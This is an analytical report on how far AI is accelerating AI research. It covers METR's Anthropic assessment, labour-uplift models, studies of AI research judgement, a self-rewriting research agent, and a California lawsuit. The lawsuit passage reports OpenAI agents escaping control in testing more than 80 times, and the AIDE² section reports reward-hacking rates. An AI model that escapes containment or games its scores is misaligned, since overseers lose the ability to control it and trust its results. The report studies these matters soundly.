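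No court has ruled on these allegations yet. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. Only incidents from before the attack bear on what OpenAI should have known at the time. A long record of them would make the attack much easier to foresee, but the total doesn't show how many came before it.

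The state doesn't need to prove what the agents intended, or whether they could intend anything. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said about its safeguards. California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, pay restitution and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total will depend on what the court counts as one violation. If it finds only one, the two defendants would pay $5,000 between them.

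OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). This doesn't help the company much on foreseeability, because it could have anticipated a danger that every major lab has identified. It may help more on fault, if no lab knew how to contain such agents reliably. In August OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring, so it evidently thought some improvement was possible. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, partly because that would discourage companies from making them. Even if no lab could reliably contain such agents in July, OpenAI still had to decide whether to run the test.

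## How much of the recent acceleration is due to AI

To say how far AI is a cause of AI progress, someone has to measure how much agents speed up a lab's research, preferably someone from outside the lab. A court can decide whether OpenAI is legally responsible for the Hugging Face attack without that measurement. METR tried to measure the speedup at Anthropic in 2026, with what it called "unprecedented access" to the company's internal data.

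Acceleration is how many times faster models' capabilities improve than in some earlier period. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. A lab's researchers could have an uplift of ten while its models improve only twice as fast, because research also depends on things other than labour.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores were for unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job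 offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

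The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on the method. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

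This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News left that out of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. The best models already get most of the questions right, so the few hard ones that remain have a large effect on how far ahead a new model seems.

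METR guesses, more tentatively, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, a lab that now moves at twice its old pace would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, its key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, to avoid helping other developers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) observes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. The redacted material might not have been decisive either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and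 that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both organisations used Anthropic's data. The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)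 calls it plausible that the company had already crossed it in July.

### A steeper slope or a single jump

If AI is making research faster, scores should keep rising more steeply. A single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress would be weaker evidence, because one unusually large or successful model could produce it.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that scores jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at the same rate as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of about 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 with the additional internal models.

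In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well. The user agrees with METR that a jump alone doesn't fit. Still, if part of the rise was a jump, the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

The unreleased models may also add less evidence than they seem to. Two of them share a date with a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models. If so, they are partly repeat measurements and don't show a separate advance.

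Even the lower estimates are higher than some specialists expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, takes the doubling as given and calculates that AI must be helping each researcher by a factor of about ten.

In Cotra's account, a model improves when a lab trains it with more compute, or when better algorithms and data get more capability from the same compute. Researchers call the second kind of gain a compute multiplier. Cotra measures overall capability by "effective compute", the product of training compute and compute multipliers.

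Suppose training compute triples every year, and better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as useful. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. Doubling the pace of progress would mean fitting two years of growth into one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithmic progress must therefore go three times as fast to make overall progress go twice as fast. If algorithms had instead been improving ninefold a year while compute tripled, algorithmic progress would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

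Cotra puts the real figure at about 2.5 to 3. She widens this to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

She then considers what the researchers need. They have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

research progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. With experiment compute fixed, doubling the speed of research requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times, which is where her range of 4 to 9 comes from.

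In the last step, Cotra accounts for her point that AI's help must keep growing just to sustain a faster pace, since the human workforce still grows at about the old rate. After several months, an uplift of 4 to 9 would no longer be enough, so she settles on about 10. She says the true figure could be much higher or lower, though Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

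Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. A staff ten times the size would speed up research less, because more people get in one another's way and some work has to happen in order. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

Her answer depends heavily on its inputs. If the acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, and compute and algorithms each triple every year as in the example above, algorithmic research needs to be only 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labour uplift of about 3.2 instead of 9. Including other developers' models therefore changes the answer by almost a factor of three.

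The amount of labour needed also depends on the exponents. With an exponent of 0.55 for labour, tripling the speed of research takes 7.4 times the labour, compared with 39 times if the exponent is 0.3. Nobody has measured the right value well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree wildly about how much a shortage of compute would hold back software progress. The split between algorithms and training compute is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

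METR's findings count against the view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in compute. If that were true, AI could hardly have produced most of a doubling while training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson (2026) draws this conclusion in *Updates from METR report*, but finds a more moderate view more plausible, in which compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. A doubling is too small to test that view. He adds that the evidence that AI caused most of the doubling is weaker if hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly.

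### The compute that ran the experiments

Karthik Tadepalli thinks experiment compute probably did speed up. He argues in a LessWrong post that a lab whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test would be foolish not to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that he takes from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

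METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in R&D compute, which is the compute a lab spends on research and experiments.

In this formula, the usefulness of an extra chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI makes labour four times as productive, a lab can quadruple its R&D compute before an extra chip becomes less useful than it was at the start. This is worth doing as long as the price of compute stays the same. Progress then rises by a factor of 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4. Because the two factors multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit according to their exponents, giving 55% to labour and 45% to compute.

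He applies this division to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. The result is 44% for AI, 36% for R&D compute, and 20% for other causes, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. AI's share is still larger than compute's, and it falls below half only because other causes account for 20%.

Comments from Anthropic's researchers support the idea that they are running more experiments. One says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another says they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If AI has removed the shortage of code, a researcher would next ask for more compute.

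The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays the same. A lab that wants many more chips for research must buy them in a tight market or take them from training runs and paying customers, so each additional chip costs more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. In that case, a lab with four times the labour would increase its compute by only about 50%, instead of quadrupling it.

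He doubts that costs rise so steeply. He also doesn't think Anthropic was simply slow to move its chips around, because he would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't argue over that every month. A much larger exponent for labour would also make METR's figure plausible. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute, and if they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the exponent for labour should be below 0.55.

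This argument is about what a sensible lab would have done, and the public figures don't show what Anthropic did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, but these sums also cover training runs and serving customers. Rapid growth in R&D compute could also explain an acceleration only if the growth was faster than before. If R&D compute had always quadrupled every year, that growth would already be part of the old pace.

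Anthropic may well have been able to afford faster growth. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. He notes that more revenue also means more money for compute. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they allocate their compute, which would help settle the matter if the figures went back to 2024 and separated research from everything else. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

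### One lab and several correct answers

An invented example shows why METR and Tadepalli could give different percentages even if they agreed about everything that happened. Suppose that in one year AI makes a lab's labour four times as productive, and the lab doubles its R&D compute. With Tadepalli's exponents, labour contributes a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Research now goes 2.14 × 1.37 = 2.93 times as fast, a gain of 1.93 over the old pace of 1.

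With both its AI and the new chips, the lab does research 2.93 times as fast as at the start. If it lost the AI but kept the chips, research would go 1.37 times as fast as at the start. The gain over the starting speed would fall from 1.93 to 0.37, a loss of 81%. If it lost the chips but kept the AI, research would go 2.14 times as fast, and the lab would lose 41% of the gain.

These percentages add up to 122% because the inputs complement each other. AI alone would have produced 59% of the gain, and the chips alone 19%. The other 22% requires both, since researchers with more ideas get more out of each chip. Removing either one loses that 22%, so it is counted twice. The manager's and the AI system's degrees of responsibility added up to more than 1 for a similar reason.

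| Question about the invented lab | AI | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the gain would it have brought alone? | 59% | 19% |
| How much of the gain would the lab lose without it? | 81% | 41% |
| What is its share if we divide the combined factor by logarithms? | 71% | 29% |
| How much would the lab lose if it had added the compute only because of AI? | 100% | 41% |

The last row matters most for the dispute. If the lab bought the chips only because AI had given its researchers so much to test, the whole gain depends on AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way, crediting AI with the effects of the compute that AI made worth adding. That would be reasonable, but readers need to know if METR did so.

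In his example, where labour and compute both quadruple, a lab that lost AI but kept the chips would lose 71% of its gain. So AI can get less than half the credit in his accounting even though most of the acceleration would disappear without it.

To judge whether AI has become a major cause of AI progress, one should ask what would happen without AI. On any of these figures, progress would slow down a lot. A government considering a limit on R&D compute should ask what would happen without the extra chips. In the invented lab, the limit would remove two-fifths of the gain. Tadepalli's argument is most useful here, because a reader who sees that AI caused 80% of the acceleration might conclude that the limit would achieve little.

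One factual disagreement remains, which is how fast Anthropic's R&D compute grew. If it grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's correction disappears.

### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys are another way to estimate labour uplift. When Anthropic polled 130 of its staff, the median answer was a factor of four.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt says he thinks a fourfold uplift is very unlikely. He takes the claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. An engineer who now finishes most coding tasks in a quarter of the time might honestly answer "four" with only those tasks in mind, though her whole job would have sped up by much less.

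Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the gain in researchers' total output without asking people, starting from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. If each line is worth as much as a line written before 2025, every model he tried gives an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. That assumption is doubtful, since Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure overstates the gain.

Outside the labs, people report smaller effects. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI multiplied the speed of their work by 3 and its value by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The estimate for speed tends to be higher because people also use AI for tasks that were hardly worth doing before. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest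 answers, which METR treats as one reason to suspect that the others are too high.

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on some tasks with AI tools and on others without. The developers believed the tools had made them faster, but they took about 20% longer on tasks where they used AI. Those tools were far weaker than today's agents, so the trial can't be used to estimate how much AI helps now. It does show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

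METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but it no longer trusts the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate how much it helps. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers also ran several agents at once. If someone spends an hour supervising three agents on three tasks, it isn't clear how long each took.

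These problems would be worse inside a frontier lab, where hardly anyone would agree to work without AI for a month. So the labs rely on surveys, some of which are weak. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no".

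The staff's estimates are still worth comparing with METR's measurement of progress. Suppose again that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, use Greenblatt's exponents, and ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With R&D compute on its old path, an uplift of 2 would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, an uplift of 4 about 1.6 times, and an uplift of 12 about 2.5 times. The lab would need an uplift of 7.4 to double the pace of progress, well above the median in Anthropic's poll.

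But if Anthropic also had twice as much R&D compute as it would have had on the old path, the uplift it needs falls to about 4.2, very close to what the staff reported. The match may be a coincidence, because Anthropic took its poll before METR's team arrived and the uplift has probably grown since. Without knowing how much R&D compute Anthropic added, we can't tell whether its staff's median answer was too low or about right.

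## Whether AI can choose what to research

AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but the size of the speedup doesn't show who decides which problems to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up an approach. Anthropic says people have the advantage in these decisions "for now". The experiments that test whether AI can make such decisions differ mainly in how much people had decided before the AI started work.

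### A fixed goal and a fixed score

Claude has the least to decide in Anthropic's speed test. Staff set the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and Claude chooses how to make the training code faster. The average speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x in under a year, and Anthropic now calls Claude superhuman at this part of research.

Claude exercises some judgement here because it has to decide which change to try next, but it doesn't have to decide whether speed is worth improving. A poor choice does little harm because timing the result soon reveals it, and Claude can make up for weak judgement by trying many changes.

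Anthropic let AI agents make more of the decisions in its project on weak models supervising stronger ones. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents proposed hypotheses, shared findings with other agents working in parallel and decided what to try next. They closed 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' result transferred poorly to production-scale models.

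The agents put in 800 hours, compared with 80 for two people who each work a 40-hour week. But at $22.50 of compute per agent-hour, a lab can easily afford the extra time.

The agents had to judge which hypotheses looked promising and when to drop one, which is part of directing research. But they could check each judgement against the score. Researchers rarely start with a measure of how much of a problem they have solved, and somebody had to find a version of this problem that allowed one.

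### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than the choice of a problem. Anthropic studied some of these in Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers investigated questions such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 points where the researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. It then showed several Claude models only the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next.

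A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it chose Claude Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each independently chooses a good next step 70% of the time. If we look only at the moments where the researcher chose badly, the model still chose well in 70% of them, so it appears to be far better.

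The model could even be much worse than the researcher. If she chose well 90% of the time and the model only 64%, the model would still make the better choice in 64% of the moments when she had chosen badly.

Anthropic acknowledges this, saying the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every research decision were either a detour or a strong move, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to take detours more than two-thirds of the time for its suggestions to win half of all the comparisons. That is only a rough guide, because many real decisions are neither.

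Anthropic ran the extra test to check whether the judge favoured other Claude models. The result counts against a strong bias of that kind, but the judge's hindsight could still distort both figures. The judge had access to the bad outcome of the researcher's detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any flaw in it stayed hidden. In the other set, the judge compared a move already known to have worked with an untested idea.

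The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, because both models were tested on the same moments and the researchers' choices didn't change. With 129 moments, chance alone could shift each figure by eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement still offers some support for Anthropic's suggestion that judgement is another skill AI can learn.

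Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a series of decisions like these. But researchers also have to notice when they may be heading the wrong way, which is difficult. The test didn't require this of the models, because Anthropic had already found the moments when a decision mattered.

### Open questions from unpublished papers

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could run a whole investigation without a score to guide them. They worked with researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a certain kind of model is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for.

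Researchers posed the questions from their own papers without hinting at promising approaches. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling AI models, and separate credit for renting chips. It chose the hypotheses, methods and evidence. The researchers then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. Because they had spent months on the same question, they could spot weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

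The graders rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding that no signal from inside the model could work after the few it tried had failed.

The agents had ideas, and both sets of authors noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents ran into trouble when they tested those hypotheses on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. When an ambitious idea failed such a test, they dropped it for a safer one. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. In each run, the agent gave up its most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

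A shortage of money doesn't explain this. One agent spent just over a third of its credit for AI models and the other about 40%. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the engineering problems they met, including rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

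The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers and got plenty of criticism. The reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the serious ones alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

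The agents were weak at two parts of directing research: deciding which results to trust and when to start again. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story, and the agents withdrew attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

If a model can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, a lab could train better judgement by using the model's reviews as the grading signal in reinforcement learning. But the AI reviewers in this experiment saw only papers that deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

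Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw nearly all the same failures, so it is less likely that a single model or piece of software caused them.

These agents fell short of a good conference paper, but the experiment doesn't show how they compare with people, because nobody gave human researchers the same question and only six days. People might not have produced an acceptable paper in that time either. The agents' unused credit and abandoned plans are therefore better evidence of poor judgement than the scores are. Labs have since released stronger models.

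It is also unclear how much this weakness holds back a frontier lab. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving metrics that people have already specified. If it is mostly improving metrics, agents with poor judgement could still do most of the work.

### Questions that AI writes for itself

The agents in that experiment chose how to investigate a question but did not choose the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates the choice of question from two others that people usually make in demonstrations of automated research: the general area and which finished results to show. For example, The AI Scientist-v2 produced a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, but its developers had picked the most promising output to submit.

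Fujimura let an agent choose the research question and reported every run of the final system. A person set the research area in a sentence or two. The agent, running on one of OpenAI's models, then listed its own questions, picked one, did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. A different model criticised the agent's best five questions, and a third model reran the finished study and reviewed it. All five runs produced a complete paper without research advice from a person. Outside AI reviewers, who read only the papers, judged them at or near the level of a conference workshop.

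The agent didn't choose entirely by its own lights, though. It followed a procedure of about 2,400 words:

1. It wrote down the first three ideas that came to mind and gave them low marks for originality.
2. It listed at least six recent technologies and described what each made possible without using its name.
3. It looked for people outside computer science who could not make some judgement because they lacked that ability, and wrote at least twelve questions.
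4. It revised or discarded questions whose answers followed from definitions, or whose results nobody could check against public data.
5. It scored the rest and picked the one with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The agent therefore chose the question and did the scoring, but it used somebody else's account of what makes a question good. Similarly, a student who picks a thesis topic with her supervisor's checklist makes the choice herself but relies partly on her supervisor's taste.

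In thirteen earlier development runs, the sentence or two about the research area seemed to strongly affect what the agent chose to study. When given no area, the agent picked a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. When the instructions specified computer science and welcomed "problems of the AI era", 9 of one model's 16 candidate questions and 8 of another's 11 were about AI or tools for it. When the instructions suggested problems in society that open data could help with, 14 of 15 candidate questions were about such problems, and the agent chose to study pollutants in drinking water.

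The agent sometimes seems to have taken its ideas from its own circumstances. In one run, 7 of 15 questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, topics that resembled the limits the instructions placed on the run. In the same run, the agent repeated about seven questions from the previous run, even though it could not see them.

These runs were not controlled comparisons. Other parts of the instructions also changed, the model changed in some cases, and Fujimura did the sorting. The choice of model also seemed to matter. Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 questions about society on Japanese institutions and data, while the OpenAI model used none.

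Human scientists also adapt to outside cues. If a government offers grants for battery research, more chemists propose work on batteries. But a chemist usually has an interest of her own before she applies and keeps it after the money runs out. Fujimura's agents started each run without any such history, so a small change in wording could lead them to a different subject. They could choose a question within an area, but these runs give little reason to think they cared which area they worked in.

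Academic scientists already use AI to help choose what to research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

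All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and they studied academics, not staff at frontier labs. Still, the pattern shows how AI can influence a person's choice. A scientist who picks from a model's list of five ideas makes a real choice, but she may never think of a sixth. If thousands of scientists get their lists from the same model, they may all overlook the same things.

### A research agent that gets rewritten

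AI might also influence research by changing how research agents work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that the company Weco AI built for this purpose. In its inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measurable goal, and edits the code until it has used up a fixed budget. In its outer loop, another agent reads and rewrites the inner agent's own program.

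The system then runs the rewritten agent on a set of research and engineering tasks and gives it a grade:

g(*a*) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here *a* is the agent, T is the number of tasks, and each r is the score that the agent's final solution to one task gets on data the agent never saw. If the rewritten agent's grade beats the best so far, the outer loop edits that agent next. Every version gets the same budget, so an agent can't raise its grade by using more.

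In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The starting agent was deliberately simplified, so about three-fifths of the improvement only brought it level with what Weco's engineers had already built, and the rest went beyond that. Two more full runs also found improvements, but the system accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

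The accepted changes included a new way of deciding which solution to work on next, and better ways of compressing and managing the agent's memory. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used for grading, including one on weather forecasting.

On a separate set of tasks, its rate of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the job properly) also fell from 55% to 32%, although nothing in the grade directly rewarded this. The production agent's rate was 39%.

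Most of the system stayed fixed. People chose the tasks, the budgets, the grading rule and the underlying models, whose parameters never changed. Weco's production agent did all the rewriting and stayed the same while the agent it edited improved seven times. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a weakly self-improving process.

Srikanth and colleagues tried using one of the improved agents as the editor. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better editor than the production agent, and more runs were too expensive. That comparison matters most for whether the process is recursive in the stronger sense, where getting better at research also makes the system better at improving itself. Even a clear success would not have given AI control of the research direction, because the loop changed how an agent pursues a goal, while people still set the goals.

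### What "led" means

AI chose most of the methods in these studies, and people set nearly all the questions:

| Study | Who set the question? | Who chose the method? | Who or what graded the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, speed test | Staff | Claude | A timer and correctness checks |
| Anthropic, supervision project | Staff | Agents | A rubric that people wrote |
| Anthropic, next-step test | Researchers | Claude, for one step | Another Claude |
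| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the unpublished papers | Agents | The same authors |
| Fujimura | An agent, within an area that a person set | The agent | AI reviewers |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Weco's staff | Agents | Scores on hidden data |

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, which might seem to show more independence than this. Readers could easily take "leads" in KSL's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, to mean that Claude was in charge, and we usually expect the leader of a research group to choose its problems.

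On Anthropic's scale, AI can lead a task that a person requested and supervises. By that definition, the agents in the supervision project led their work, even though people chose the problem and wrote the rubric.

According to IT之家, Anthropic drew its sample of tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. One Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude assigned the rating. These records may miss much of the human contribution. If an engineer spends a week deciding what to try and then types a one-line request, Claude would appear from the records to have worked from very little.

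The steep rise in this share since February may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. A task counts as led by AI only once it reaches the fourth level of the scale. If many tasks were already close to that level, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them up to it at once. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily give AI a quarter of the influence, since choosing what to try in the next big training run may be a very small part of the work.

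OpenAI is more explicit about who directs the work. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could become extremely productive without ever choosing a project.

OpenAI's success rates, such as the 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, measure how well agents do what researchers ask. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring reliability, but it probably excludes much of the work where research judgement matters most. For example, it is much harder to tell whether an agent was right to abandon a hypothesis than whether it fixed a crash.

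How often people intervene comes closer to measuring who directs the research. Researchers stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but some interventions matter much more than others. Telling an agent that it is testing the wrong hypothesis redirects the research in a way that giving it a missing file does not. Interventions could also become rarer either because agents need less guidance or because researchers no longer read the agents' work closely enough to give any.

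High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the output of OpenAI's agents, which fits the view that people choose the direction. But the amount of text is a poor guide to how important a decision is. An agent might use ten words to recommend abandoning a project and ten thousand lines of code to build its replacement.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far AI has automated research. One measure they propose is how researchers divide their time. If agents take over the experiments and researchers use the time saved to compare possible projects, people are probably still choosing the direction. If researchers also spend less time comparing projects, a lab would need to find out who is comparing them, for example by recording who first proposed each project, what alternatives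 people considered and who rejected them.

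## Whether people still decide the goals, compute, tools and stopping points

A record of who proposed and rejected each project would show who had the formal authority to choose. But people at a lab decide something in practice only if they also know enough to use that authority and can enforce the result. A head teacher with the authority to cancel a school trip, for example, still needs to hear about the storm and be able to reach the bus driver. OpenAI's statement that its people set priorities and decide when to pause is mainly about authority.

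### Goals

Anthropic sets out how it wants its models to behave in *Claude’s constitution*, and OpenAI does the same in its Model Spec. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models but not fully to some specialised ones. Its first priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, including a decision to shut it down.

The companies have full authority over these documents, but a document changes a model only through training, which needs far more examples and grades than staff could write. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so Anthropic doesn't rely on human feedback alone. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says Claude also writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses. Anthropic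 can use all of this to train later versions. Pachocki says that at OpenAI, the grader that checks a model's behaviour against such a document is "usually" an AI too.

Suppose a user shares a business plan that she is proud of and that will probably fail. One response tells her so at once. Another starts with the plan's strengths and raises the problem as a question. A third praises the plan without mentioning the problem. If the company's document requires honesty and kindness, a model that ranks the third response last is applying a rule that people wrote. But the document doesn't settle which of the first two is better, so the model's ranking of those is a choice that people left open, and its successor is trained on that choice.

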